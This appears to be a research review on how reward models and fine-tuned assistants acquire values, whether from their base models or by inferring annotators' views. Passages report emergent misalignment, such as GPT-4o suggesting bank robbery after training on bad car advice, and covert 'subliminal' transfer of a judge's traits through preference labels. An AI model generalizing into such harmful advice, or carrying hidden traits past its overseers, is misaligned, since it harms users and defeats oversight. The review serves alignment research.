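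When ranking words for the best thing, Llama-based models placed agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models placed communion words higher. The average rankings differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the rankings followed bell curves, a random draw from the higher group would beat one from the lower group about 61% of the time. Llama-based models favored agency only relative to Gemma-based ones, since their ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words (3.7 on average) than agency words (2.3). The top ten for Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

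The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing instead of the best. This suggests a difference in values, because a model that simply gave some words high scores would do so for both questions. The evidence is weaker for authority, loyalty and sanctity, because Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher for both questions, and Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher for both.

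### The difference exists before reward training

Christian and colleagues then checked the language models themselves. Llama 3.2 3B ranked agency words higher by probability than Gemma 2 2B did, while Gemma ranked communion words higher. This was true of both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions.

They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward model. The formula behind DPO makes this possible, since it expresses a reward through the ratio of the probabilities that two models give an answer. A plain ratio gives extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would ever use, so the researchers weighted it by the average probability:

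score(token) = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p is the token's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score of about 85,500 shared tokens, at 0.50. "Love" scored −0.39, lower than every other token except a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models tested, with model sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

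### How much survives training on labels

To see how preference labels affect this difference, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same labels and settings for both. They used two datasets with no overlap: Skywork, with about 77,000 preference pairs, and subsets of Unified Feedback with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and ran the token search on each copy.

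During training on Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. It narrowed as Gemma's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and Llama's rose for communion words such as "families". It stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed. Training made two passes through the data, so by then the models had trained on only about two thirds of the labels.

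The source of the labels made little difference to the final gap between Llama and Gemma, but reducing that gap took roughly 100,000 labeled pairs or more. Every run made two passes over its data, so runs with more labels also had more training steps, and either could have narrowed the gap.

Other comparisons suggest that the base model's influence can last longer. A reward model built on Qwen, a third model family, favored communion even more than Gemma did. Its gap with Llama didn't narrow during training on Skywork and remained after training on 106,000 Unified Feedback pairs. Two public reward models from another team still differed strongly after more than 630,000 pairs. That team used a training method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved the model's leanings.

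These experiments are strong evidence that identical labels can produce reward models with different values, but they are limited as evidence about annotators. The controlled runs started from instruction-tuned models, so the reward models could have inherited some leanings from that tuning, although the pretrained versions already showed the same pattern. More importantly, the researchers never compared annotators with different values. They used two datasets to check that the result didn't depend on a single dataset, so similar results from both don't show that the choice of annotators is irrelevant.

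### The base model can also affect the assistant directly

An assistant can keep its starting opinions even when the labels are about those opinions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answered differently. They fine-tuned 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different mixtures of these answers, so that the copies ranged from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic. They then trained each copy on an equal mixture. Further fine-tuning on sample answers brought every copy close to an even balance, but DPO left the copies near where they started. Balancing a strongly partisan copy with DPO took a clear majority of labels from the other side.

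This follows from how DPO works. Rearranging its formula gives:

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

The labels determine how far the assistant moves from its starting point. If half of the labels favor each answer, the two rewards are equal and the last factor is 1, so the odds don't change.

A separate reward model doesn't have this anchor. Balanced labels on a question push the scores of its two answers together, whichever answer the base model preferred. Liu and colleagues' result is therefore evidence about assistants rather than reward models. But when developers train an assistant with a reward model, they usually add a penalty for drifting from the assistant's starting point, which has the same anchoring effect. Pretraining can therefore influence an assistant through both the reward model's scores and the assistant's own starting point.

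### Changing the annotators

The small Stanford experiment described earlier varied the annotators but kept the same base model. It trained one model each for the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, using about 600 labels from PRISM's unguided conversations. None showed a reliable tendency to match its own country's survey opinions. The write-up is a forum post that the site automatically rejected under its rule against text written largely by language models, so it deserves less weight than a reviewed paper.

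All four models matched American and British opinion best, with a similarity of about 0.74, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for Chile and Mexico. A model's "own-country advantage" is its match with its own country minus its average match with the other three. It was about +0.02 for the American and British models, −0.03 for the Chilean one and −0.02 for the Mexican one, and none of these differed reliably from zero.

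Four identical models would have produced nearly the same numbers. If every model matches the United States and the United Kingdom at 0.74 and the other two countries at 0.71, the American model's advantage is 0.74 − 0.72 = +0.02 and the Chilean model's is 0.71 − 0.73 = −0.02. Comparing different models on the same country is more informative, and the British model matched Chilean opinion slightly better than the Chilean model did. Training did leave small differences in style, such as more colons from the American model and more question marks from the British one.

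The experiment could easily have missed a real effect. In the earlier example, where two groups prefer the formal answer 51% and 49% of the time, even an ideal reasoner given 600 independent labels would identify the right group only about 69% of the time. The labels were also noisy, since the two answers in a pair could differ by as little as two points on PRISM's 100-point scale. Participants wrote their own prompts, so the four sets of labels differed in subject as well as in who gave them. And a model with half a billion parameters may have learned little about Chilean opinion during pretraining.

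### A larger test with different groups

There appears to be no larger replication of the country experiment, but Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a bigger test of a related question in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Everyone rated answers from the same set of 1,761, which avoids the problem of different groups asking about different things. They then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from one group at a time. A language model scored the trained models' answers.

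The group made a small difference to the quality that its members had rated:

- Models trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness scored 0.049 higher on it than those trained on conservatives' ratings.
- Models trained on white participants' ratings of emotional awareness scored 0.046 higher on it than those trained on Black participants' ratings.
- Models trained on women's ratings of toxicity scored 0.035 lower on it than those trained on men's ratings.

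None of these differences carried over to the other quality. For example, training on liberals' rather than conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness had no significant effect on toxicity.

This null result is more informative than the Stanford one because training on emotional awareness did affect toxicity. When Ali and colleagues trained a model on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness, its emotional awareness rose by 0.083 and its toxicity fell by about 0.15, compared with an untrained model. If the difference in emotional awareness between liberals and conservatives had carried over to toxicity in the same proportion, the toxicity gap would have been about 0.09, larger than any group difference in the study. The models seem to have learned a general idea of a better answer that carried over to toxicity, while the differences between the groups did not.

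That is some evidence against claim 2, which holds that a reward model uses its annotators' traits to score unlabeled domains. But the study tested assistants, used only prompts about gender, and didn't measure the assistants' political opinions. Liberals and conservatives may also differ over emotional awareness but not over toxicity, in which case a model that had correctly inferred its annotators' group would show no toxicity gap. The ratings give some support for this, since politics was associated with ratings of emotional awareness but not of toxicity.

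### A judge's taste can pass through labels

An AI annotator can transmit a trait through labels that seem to have nothing to do with it. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), the student and the judge were two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The experiment had four steps:

1. The student continued lists of numbers, giving five continuations for each prompt.
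2. The researchers told the judge that it loved a certain animal, and measured how much this instruction raised or lowered the probability of each continuation.
3. They labeled the continuation with the largest rise as the winner and the one with the smallest rise or largest fall as the loser.
4. They trained the student on these labels and asked for its favorite of five animals.

They also trained a student on the same pairs with winners and losers swapped, and a control student on labels from a judge with no favorite animal. The results with DPO were:

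| Judge's animal | Change from the control | Change with swapped labels | Total difference | Questions on which the normal student favored the animal more than the swapped one did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 | 82% |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 | 96% |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 | 52% |

The changes are in points on the study's preference scale. The effect was clear for cats and lions but close to zero for pandas. A second round of judging and training increased the effect for all three animals when the student trained only on the winning continuations, but reduced it when the student trained with DPO.

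The judge determined which two of the five continuations formed each pair, as well as which of the two won. There are 20 ways to pick a winner and a loser from five, so each selection could carry up to 4.3 bits, compared with the single bit that Magistrali and colleagues attribute to each label. The labels still mattered, since swapping them reversed the effect for cats and lions.

The procedure also depends on the judge's internal probabilities, which an ordinary annotator never provides. In a test much closer to real annotation, the researchers showed the judge two continuations and asked which it preferred, and the effect mostly disappeared or reversed. The normal student favored the animal more than the swapped student did on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, where 50% would mean no effect. With a judge fine-tuned to love the animal and also told that it did,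 the figures were 2%, 84% and 62%.

### Does the labeler need the same base model?

Magistrali and colleagues did not test other pairings of student and judge. Evidence on such pairings comes mostly from a related setup, in which a student model trains on number sequences written by a teacher model with a hidden preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no clear transfer in six tests between OLMo and Qwen models.

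Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used much smaller models and many more runs in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, and found that transfer between different models is possible but usually weak. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of runs succeeded, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among the successes. When they had different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% succeeded, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between the Pythia and OLMo families, 14% succeeded, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

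Traits pass between model families more easily when the training text has meaning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* notes that when the method of Aden-Ali and colleagues uses one model to choose ordinary preference pairs, training on those pairs can change students built on other models.

Political and religious leanings can also pass between model families. Liu and colleagues had Llama teachers with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, including grade-school mathematics, then fine-tuned smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the answers. In every combination they tested, the student of the teacher that leaned toward one group agreed with that group more than the other teacher's student did. The teachers wrote out their mathematics answers but gave only option labels for the other two test sets. One of those sets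 had just two options per question, so a leaning can pass between families even when each example records only a choice between two options. However, the students were trained on a teacher's own answers to questions, not on a judge's preferences between a student's answers.

A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but it makes hidden transfer through number sequences much stronger. None of these experiments shows how much a shared base model matters when a judge only chooses between the student's own answers.

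### Why this is not the same as inferring a worldview

Any base model trained on enough text can learn the links between people's tastes and opinions that the worldview hypothesis relies on. The inference should therefore work with many different base models and could become more accurate as they improve.

The link between cats and a list of numbers is specific to Qwen's internal probabilities. A person who loves cats has no reason to prefer those numbers, so human labels would not carry this signal. A student can also pick up the signal without representing the judge, because training on the chosen numbers changes weights that affect its answers about animals.

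The result is therefore weak evidence that reward models infer their human annotators' views. The result matters more for AI feedback, especially when the reward model and the AI annotator share a base model. The reward model could then acquire some of the annotator's leanings without inferring what kind of annotator it has. An experimenter who saw the same leanings in both could wrongly conclude that the reward model had inferred the annotator's worldview.

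### Labels that select among personas

The base-model and worldview accounts can also be combined. The base model would determine which personas are available, how likely each is at the start, and what opinions each holds. The labels would then select among them.

An invented example shows what this account predicts. Suppose there are two types of annotator, one that values freedom most and one that values love most. Before seeing any labels, a Llama-like model gives the freedom type a probability of 80% and a Gemma-like model gives it 20%. Both models then see the same labels, each of which favors the freedom type as weakly as the recipe labels favored type A in the earlier example:

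| Labels seen | Llama-like model's probability of the freedom type | Gemma-like model's probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| 100 | 97% | 65% | 32 points |
| 300 | 99.9% | 99% | 1 point |

Two ideal reasoners with different starting probabilities would thus nearly agree after a few hundred labels. The real reward models still differed after tens of thousands of labels. Different starting probabilities can explain this lasting gap only if the labels give little information about the annotators, for example because the annotators were too varied for their choices to identify them as one type.

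The two base models might also attribute different opinions to the same type of person. Both might infer that the annotators are careful and well educated, but one might predict that such people value freedom most, and the other that they value love most. More labels about recipes or code would never resolve that difference. A simpler explanation is that the models inferred nothing about the annotators, and training didn't much change the features behind their scores for these words.

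Researchers are also unsure why training has unexpected effects more generally. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) list three proposed explanations: selection of a persona, ordinary learning from the data, and the geometry of a model's internal state. They argue that testing these explanations requires far more examples than researchers had, so they built 6,575 datasets that produce such effects. Because those datasets contain sample answers rather than preference labels, researchers can use them to test the general idea of persona selection, but not whether a reward model has inferred who its annotators are.

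So far, there is much stronger evidence that reward models inherit these opinions from the base model than that they extrapolate them from annotators. Changing the base model changed reward models' values on questions far from ordinary preference data, while changing the annotators has reliably affected only how reward models score the qualities those annotators rated. But the two kinds of experiment are not equally sensitive, because Llama and Gemma may differ much more from each other than liberal and conservative annotators do when they judge everyday answers.

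Training on the same labels made the Llama- and Gemma-based reward models more similar, though they still differed. Of the results, this one best fits the combined account. If training on the labels selected a persona like the annotators, both models should have moved toward the annotators' ranking of words such as "freedom" and "love". Nobody has asked the annotators for that ranking, so we cannot rule out that the models moved toward a generic idea of a good answer instead.

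## Does training on one topic shift a language model's views on others?

The clearest evidence that training on one subject can change a language model's views on others comes from assistants rather than reward models. Researchers fine-tune an assistant to reproduce sample answers about one subject word by word, then ask it about other subjects. Its views on those subjects often change too, but not always in the direction the sample answers would suggest.

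### Openly political answers

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning a model on one topic shifts its views on others. GPT-4 wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of about 6,000 questions on crime and guns, economics, gender, immigration, race and science. After removing questions that touched on more than one topic, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on 1,000 answers on one topic with one leaning. GPT-4 then graded the fine-tuned models' answers as left, neutral or right.

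Training a model on one topic usually shifted its views on the others in the same political direction. For example, GPT-3.5 leaned strongly right on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. As few as 100 examples shifted the models' views across topics, and the effect persisted when political examples made up only 2% of the training data. Chen and colleagues warned that annotators could cause such shifts by accident if their politics influenced the training data.

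GPT-3.5 shifted more than Llama 2 7B, and in a separate comparison of model sizes, larger models were also easier to shift. These results fit claim 3, that extrapolation grows with capability, but they may also arise because larger models learn the training answers more thoroughly. Mukherjee and colleagues compared models that had learned a behavior equally well and found little difference between 7 and 14 billion parameters.

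GPT-4 wrote the training answers and graded the results, so a model might only have learned phrases that GPT-4 classifies as partisan. Chen and colleagues raised this objection themselves and added a standard political questionnaire to address it. The training answers also took sides on some of the most divisive issues in American politics. Political text often pairs opinions on guns with opinions on immigration, so a base model has far more evidence linking those two than linking either to recipes.

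### Economics answers and opinions about crime

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat used much milder material in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions, written in dry academic prose that never mentioned parties or politicians. One set of answers favored free markets, another favored redistribution, and a third was balanced. The free-market and redistribution answers were both defensible on the facts.

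The researchers then asked about other subjects and had GPT-4.1 grade each answer from 0 (right-leaning) to 1 (left-leaning). For each subject:

shift = average grade of the fine-tuned model's answers − average grade of the original model's answers

They used these shifts to measure two properties. Breadth is the range of subjects on which the shift clearly differs from zero. Amplification is how much larger the shift is than the one from few-shot prompting, which puts a few training examples (here five) in the model's instructions without changing its weights.

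The shifts reached beyond political subjects such as criminal justice to everyday ones such as vacations and food. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely moved. These are the average shifts on subjects outside the training data:

| Model | Training answers | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Right-leaning economics | −0.186 |
| GPT-4.1 | Left-leaning economics | +0.168 |
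| GPT-4.1 | Right-leaning business and finance advice | −0.135 |
| GPT-4.1 | Left-leaning business and finance advice | +0.131 |
| GPT-4.1 | Workplace advice stressing diversity and inclusion | +0.152 |
| Gemma-3 12B | Right-leaning economics | −0.04 |
| Gemma-3 12B | Left-leaning economics | +0.09 |

The business and workplace answers resemble material that a company might use, and any slant in them is incidental to the task. The 50 workplace examples produced a shift 90% as large as the one from 200 left-leaning economics answers. Rewriting the economics answers in an assistant's usual friendly tone weakened the effect. The effect was also weaker with Gemma-3, an open model from Google, although the training method was different too.

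Training on the balanced answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right, so part of the rightward shift may come from the subject, economics, or the academic style rather than the slant. Comparing the right-trained model with the left-trained one avoids this problem, because both learned from answers to the same questions in the same style. The two models ended up 0.354 apart, about a third of the scale.

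The grading seems sound. Three other AI judges, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, gave almost the same results, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, and the pattern also appeared when the models chose between two options without a judge. On an outside set of survey questions, however, the changes looked small. The score for partisan lean was +0.05 before training, +0.01 after right-leaning training and +0.07 after left-leaning training.

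Few-shot prompting reproduced most of the shift on new economics questions but much less of it on other topics, especially for the right-leaning answers. Graham and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning amplifies the spread. But the prompted model saw five examples while the fine-tuned model learned from 200, and even an ideal reasoner would draw a weaker conclusion about the writer from five answers. Another test avoids this problem. When the researchers told the original model that it was an economist who valued market efficiency, its tone changed a lot but its ideology moved less coherently than after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning only selected a persona the model already had, naming the persona should have worked about as well.

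Some of the results don't look like a worldview. Graham and colleagues asked the models 160 questions about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork in the road. The original model chose the option associated with "right" (including clockwise and starboard) 47% of the time, compared with 54 to 55% for the right-trained models and 39 to 42% for the left-trained ones. Conservatives aren't known to prefer turning right, so this effect probably arises because "left" and "right" have both political and directional meanings. It is a clear case of training spreading through a shared feature, and the same process could account for some of the political shifts.

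Training also made the models less resistant to extreme ideas in general. The right-trained economics model's score for extreme content rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions that invited hard-right views, and from 0.11 to 0.31 on questions that invited hard-left views. A conservative outlook alone would explain the second increase only if the model answered those questions with extreme right-wing views.

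### Music, bird names and sports teams

Economics is close to politics, so training on musical taste is a better test of how far opinions can spread. Graham and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to 100 questions about music. One set of answers preferred country music, and the other preferred pop, indie and hip-hop. Neither set mentioned politics, but training on the first shifted the model right on other subjects and training on the second shifted it left, much as the economics training had.

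The answers still contained many clues about who might have written them. One right-coded answer, about music for children, recommended real songs whose lyrics "aren't filthy", which expresses a moral attitude as well as a taste. A recorded choice between two recipes contains no such remarks. Without access to the intended labels, six AI judges classified the music answers and test options as left- or right-coded, and agreed with the researchers in 92% of cases.

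Another pair of music datasets tested a case like the Shakers, whose mix of views can't be predicted from their traditionalism alone. One was written in the voice of a snobbish professor of classical music, and the other welcomed all kinds of music. The model trained on the professor's voice moved right on some subjects but left on the environment. Graham and colleagues suggest this is because a snobbish professor doesn't fit neatly on the political right. We would expect such a mix if the model had inferred a type of person, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results, and random variation could also produce a few reversals.

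The researchers rewrote accurate food-safety answers in the voice of a wellness magazine, keeping the same content. Training GPT-4.1 on these rewrites made its answers more credulous on all 12 other subjects, by 0.24 to 0.53 on a scale from scientific to credulous. But the grade on the control questions rose too, by 0.27, so some of the apparent change in belief is probably just the model using the magazine's voice in all its answers.

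*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds. The model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century on other subjects too. Bird names have no political content, but the model still connected them to a period and to how people wrote then.

The bird names are much stronger evidence than recipe choices. Suppose an old name is 50 times as common in 19th-century writing as in modern writing. Two independent examples would then multiply the odds that the writer is from the 19th century by 2,500. In the earlier recipe example, each label adds about 0.020 nats, so the same change in odds would take about 390 labels, assuming all the annotators were of one type.

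The experiment on southern and coastal sports teams had the opposite outcome. Terry trained each copy of Qwen2.5-32B on about 100 answers to a single question about its favorite team. Terry predicted that the southern copy would become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal, then asked both to rate their support for nine things, such as abortion and the Republican Party, from 0 to 9.

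The prediction failed because the two models, though often different from the original, mostly resembled each other. Both expressed more support than the original for gun rights, usually a conservative position, and also for abortion. When Terry asked for reasons, the models' explanations sometimes contradicted their ratings. After rating its support for gay marriage at 1, the southern model sometimes wrote that it had meant to answer 9.

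Terry suggests that training may have taught the models to express opinions at all, since the original model usually denied having any, or may have made them less coherent. Either effect could change their answers without giving them a political leaning.

The training data may also not describe a believable person. Real fans support a few teams and dislike their rivals, but each model learned to name every professional team in its region as its favorite. A team's location is also a weak clue to politics, since millions of liberals live in the South. The sports data resemble ordinary preference labels more than the economics answers do, because they record only choices, and those choices are only loosely connected to politics. The failure is therefore evidence against expecting strong extrapolation from recipe labels, though a result from one pair of models and nine questions isn't conclusive.

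### A persona inside the model

Research on harmful behavior provides the best evidence for a persona mechanism. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) investigated why training an assistant on bad answers in one area can make it behave badly in others. For example, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

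The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They trained it on GPT-4o's base model because they expected the relevant features to have formed during pretraining. One feature became much more active after the model was trained on incorrect answers than after it was trained on correct ones. In pretraining text, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains.

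When the researchers added the feature to the original model's internal activity, the model gave harmful answers. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made harmful answers less common. The subtraction nearly eliminated them in a model trained on insecure code but worked less well in one trained on bad legal advice, so the feature isn't the whole explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the paper based on this work, describes several such features, one of which controlled the behavior most strongly.

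That is more direct evidence of a persona than a change in answers alone, because it links behavior on many subjects to one internal feature with a recognizable meaning. But the evidence concerns villainous personas, not conservative or liberal ones. Graham and colleagues leave testing for a single hidden identity to future work and say the cause of the political shifts is still unknown. They cite a separate study that found "general political neurons" linking a model's stances across topics. Freezing such neurons is one proposed way to keep training on one topic from shifting a model's views on others.

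OpenAI recommends thinking about fine-tuning by asking, "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on?" and how that person would act in other situations. This person is someone who would write the training answers, and isn't necessarily the person who chose them. The same is true in Astral Codex Ten's account of assistants trained on human feedback.

A model may learn such a broad solution because it is easier than a narrow one. Soligo and colleagues reached that conclusion about harmful behavior, according to Graham and colleagues. Increasing one feature for free-market thinking would fit all 200 economics answers. To confine the change to economics, the model would also have to make it depend on the subject, which training on economics alone does not reward.

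### When training spreads and when it stays local

But the effects of training often fail to spread when developers want them to. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". In the experience of Lindsey's team at Anthropic, efforts to shape the character of the company's assistant, Claude, often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

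Zhao and colleagues try to explain the difference with the persona hierarchy model. They propose that a language model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, and that this persona influences the others it can adopt. Training that changes the default persona should therefore affect the model in other contexts, while training under an instruction that calls up a very different persona should affect it only under that instruction.

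The results from 120 fine-tuned models fit this prediction (see the earlier discussion of personas). To look for a mechanism, Zhao and colleagues replaced parts of a fine-tuned model's internal state with the corresponding parts from the original model. When a behavior had spread widely, replacing the state at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which is the same in every conversation, tended to remove more of it. When a behavior had stayed local, replacing the state at the opening instruction removed more.

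In the earlier experiment with the playful instruction, Zhao and colleagues measured narrowness as how much more often a behavior appeared under the training instruction than under others. For sycophancy, first matching the playful persona to the default one reduced narrowness from 26.0 points to 5.6. Matching it to one of three other characters, such as an angel, reduced narrowness only to between 11 and 14 points. The default persona therefore seems to matter most, but part of the effect came from the extra training, whatever persona it used.

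Graham and colleagues' finding about tone appears to contradict this account. Answers in the usual assistant tone are closer to the default persona, but they produced a weaker political shift than academic answers did. However, Zhao and colleagues varied the instruction before the question, while Graham and colleagues varied the style of the answer. A model already assigns fairly high probability to answers in its usual tone, so learning them may require a smaller change to the default persona. Zhao and colleagues also measured how effects spread from one instruction to another, not from one subject to another, so their results don't show whether a change to the default persona would carry a view on taxes over to immigration.

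Later training can also erase most of an effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the effect of training a model on documents about misaligned AI after pretraining but before it learned to reason step by step. The documents made the model less aligned in situations close to those they described. The effect mostly disappeared after the reasoning training, and it did not extend to more realistic tests of chat and longer tasks. Most studies of surprising spread across topics, by contrast, test a model right after fine-tuning it on a small, uniform dataset, when any effect should be largest. Researchers are also more likely to publish a surprising spread than another case where the effect stayed within the training topic.

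Earlier training also affects what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the principles they were supposed to follow before giving them identical fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values, depending on which principles the documents described. Similarly, reward models trained on identical labels could end up with different opinions if their base models had learned different explanations for such choices. This would fit the lasting differences between reward models built on Llama and Gemma.

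### From sample answers to preference labels

Reward models and assistants start from the same base models, so the links between opinions that appeared in these experiments are available to a reward model too. Training uses those links differently for the two kinds of model.

A model trained on a sample answer learns from everything in it, including the tone and vocabulary. One of Graham and colleagues' right-leaning economics answers is about 145 words long. If that is typical, their 200 examples contain about 29,000 words in a single voice. By contrast, 200 preference labels carry at most 200 bits about the people who gave them, even if the answers being compared are just as long.

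Comparisons also cancel whatever the two answers share. In the weighted-sum model described earlier, a training step depends on the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. If both answers to an economics question favor free markets, the slant cancels and the reward model learns nothing about it from the label. Similarly, *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) warns that, for assistants, methods for selecting sample answers may not work for the pairs used in DPO. But comparisons can spread a trait when the chosen answers consistently differ from the rejected ones, as Blank and colleagues' experiment on sycophancy showed.

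Training on bare choices may also affect only how a model chooses among given options. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) fine-tuned language models on people's multiple-choice survey answers about one topic at a time. The models' predictions then came closer to people's answers on nearly every other topic, perhaps partly because they had learned how widely people's answers usually vary. But models fine-tuned on such answers showed no visible change in how they answered open-ended questions.

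The number of voices may matter more than the format. Suppose a label compares a free-market answer with a redistributive one. Right-leaning annotators choose the free-market answer 80% of the time, and left-leaning ones choose it 20% of the time. In a pool that is 60% right-leaning, it wins

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%

of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores should settle at ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. If all the annotators leaned right, it would settle at ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.39. Each label from the mixed pool also carries much less evidence about which way the annotators lean: about 0.029 nats, compared with 0.83 for the uniform pool. Sample answers in a single voice have no opposing examples to hold the model back, which may be one reason why fine-tuning pushed GPT-4.1 further than prompting did.

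A reward model's opinions could still spread to other topics when developers use its scores to train an assistant. OpenAI found that bad behavior spread both when a model learned from sample answers and when reinforcement learning rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for giving incorrect information. A reward model that leaned right only on economics might therefore produce an assistant that also leaned right on immigration, even if the reward model scored left- and right-leaning answers on immigration equally. Anyone who tested only the assistant could mistake this for extrapolation by the reward model.

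Tests of reward models in new domains usually check whether they still pick the better answer. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains reward models on one collection of preferences and tests them on others to see whether they learned something general or only the patterns of one dataset. A similar test could measure opinions. It could pair Graham and colleagues' right-leaning and left-leaning answers to the same question and have an AI annotator choose the same side every time, so that the labels again reflect one consistent set of views. If a reward model trained on those labels showed no preference between the immigration answers, extrapolation from recipe labels would be very unlikely.

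## What should a reward model do where annotators disagree or were never asked?

Suppose a reward model could predict exactly how its cooking and coding annotators would judge the two immigration answers. Its developers would still have to decide whether its scores should follow that prediction. The annotators might change their minds if they knew more, they might not resemble the people who use the assistant, and they might disagree with one another.

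### Five possible targets

On a subject that nobody judged, a reward model could aim for at least five things:

| Target | Scores for the two immigration answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What these annotators would say | Higher for the answer most of them would choose | They may not represent anyone else |
| What they would say on reflection | Higher for the answer they would choose after learning and thinking more | Nobody has observed those choices |
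| What a wider public would say | Higher for the answer most of the public would choose | Developers have to decide which public |
| A spread of views | In proportion to each side's support, or highest for an answer that explains both sides | Someone has to decide which views to include |
| No preference | Equal | The base model's leaning stays in place |

Reflection matters because many labels depend on what the annotator assumed. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen. A value judgment is "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" otherwise. They argue that many preference labels, perhaps most, are non-basic. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. Someone who wants less immigration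 because of a mistaken belief about wages also makes a non-basic judgment. To predict that person's view on reflection, a reward model would have to correct the belief but keep what the person cares about. Developers could check such predictions only by asking people again after they had studied the question, and ordinary preference data don't include these second answers.

Developers can aim for a wider public without surveying it. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, so that they could report a majority view they didn't share. This relies on annotators knowing what others think, which may be harder for immigration than for recipes. Coyne describes another approach, Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside group chosen to be representative writes the principles and a language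 model applies them.

If a reward model gave opposing answers equal scores, the assistant would keep the opinion it had from pretraining, as it does when DPO uses balanced labels, rather than become neutral.

### Is an informed guess better than none?

The best argument for extrapolating is that a reward model gives every answer a score, and the assistant's training uses that score whatever it is based on. If the annotators' outlook doesn't determine the score, the base model's biases or incidental features of style will. An estimate of what some real people would want is at least tied to human judgment. Much extrapolation is also useful. For example, annotators can't judge every new kind of fraud, but a reward model that has learned what they object to in familiar kinds can give low scores to answers involving new ones.

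The case against starts from what the annotators agreed to do. A company hired them to judge whether answers were helpful, and nobody chose them to speak for the public on immigration. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can have, and each implies a different target:

- **Extension:** annotators apply the designers' judgment. The target is what the company would want, and the company can overrule them.
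- **Evidence:** annotators help to establish a fact or a community's standards. Coyne considers this role unsuitable where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter.
- **Authority:** annotators have a right to decide because they represent the public. For this, the company has to choose them randomly or representatively and accept their decisions.

The private politics of someone who annotates cooking answers are not the target in any of these roles, unless the developers recruited annotators as a sample of some population. OpenAI did nearly the opposite for InstructGPT. According to Coyne, it tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time.

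Extrapolation also spreads mistakes. Language models often exaggerate how closely opinions go together, so a reward model could attribute views to its annotators that they don't hold. Annotators who label only recipes would never see the error. Extrapolation could also make responsibility unclear. Coyne warns that a company may appear to transfer responsibility to its annotators while keeping most of the control. The company could blame annotators for an extrapolated opinion they had never expressed.

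Defenders of extrapolation can fairly reply that the alternatives have no more authority, since nobody voted for the base model's leanings either, and that a poor estimate of people's views may be better than none. But this is a stronger argument for asking people about immigration than for inferring their views on it from their judgments about recipes. Coyne recommends different procedures for different kinds of questions. The company could decide the assistant's tone, people with relevant knowledge could judge medication doses, and a representative group could decide whether the assistant should take sides in a political controversy.

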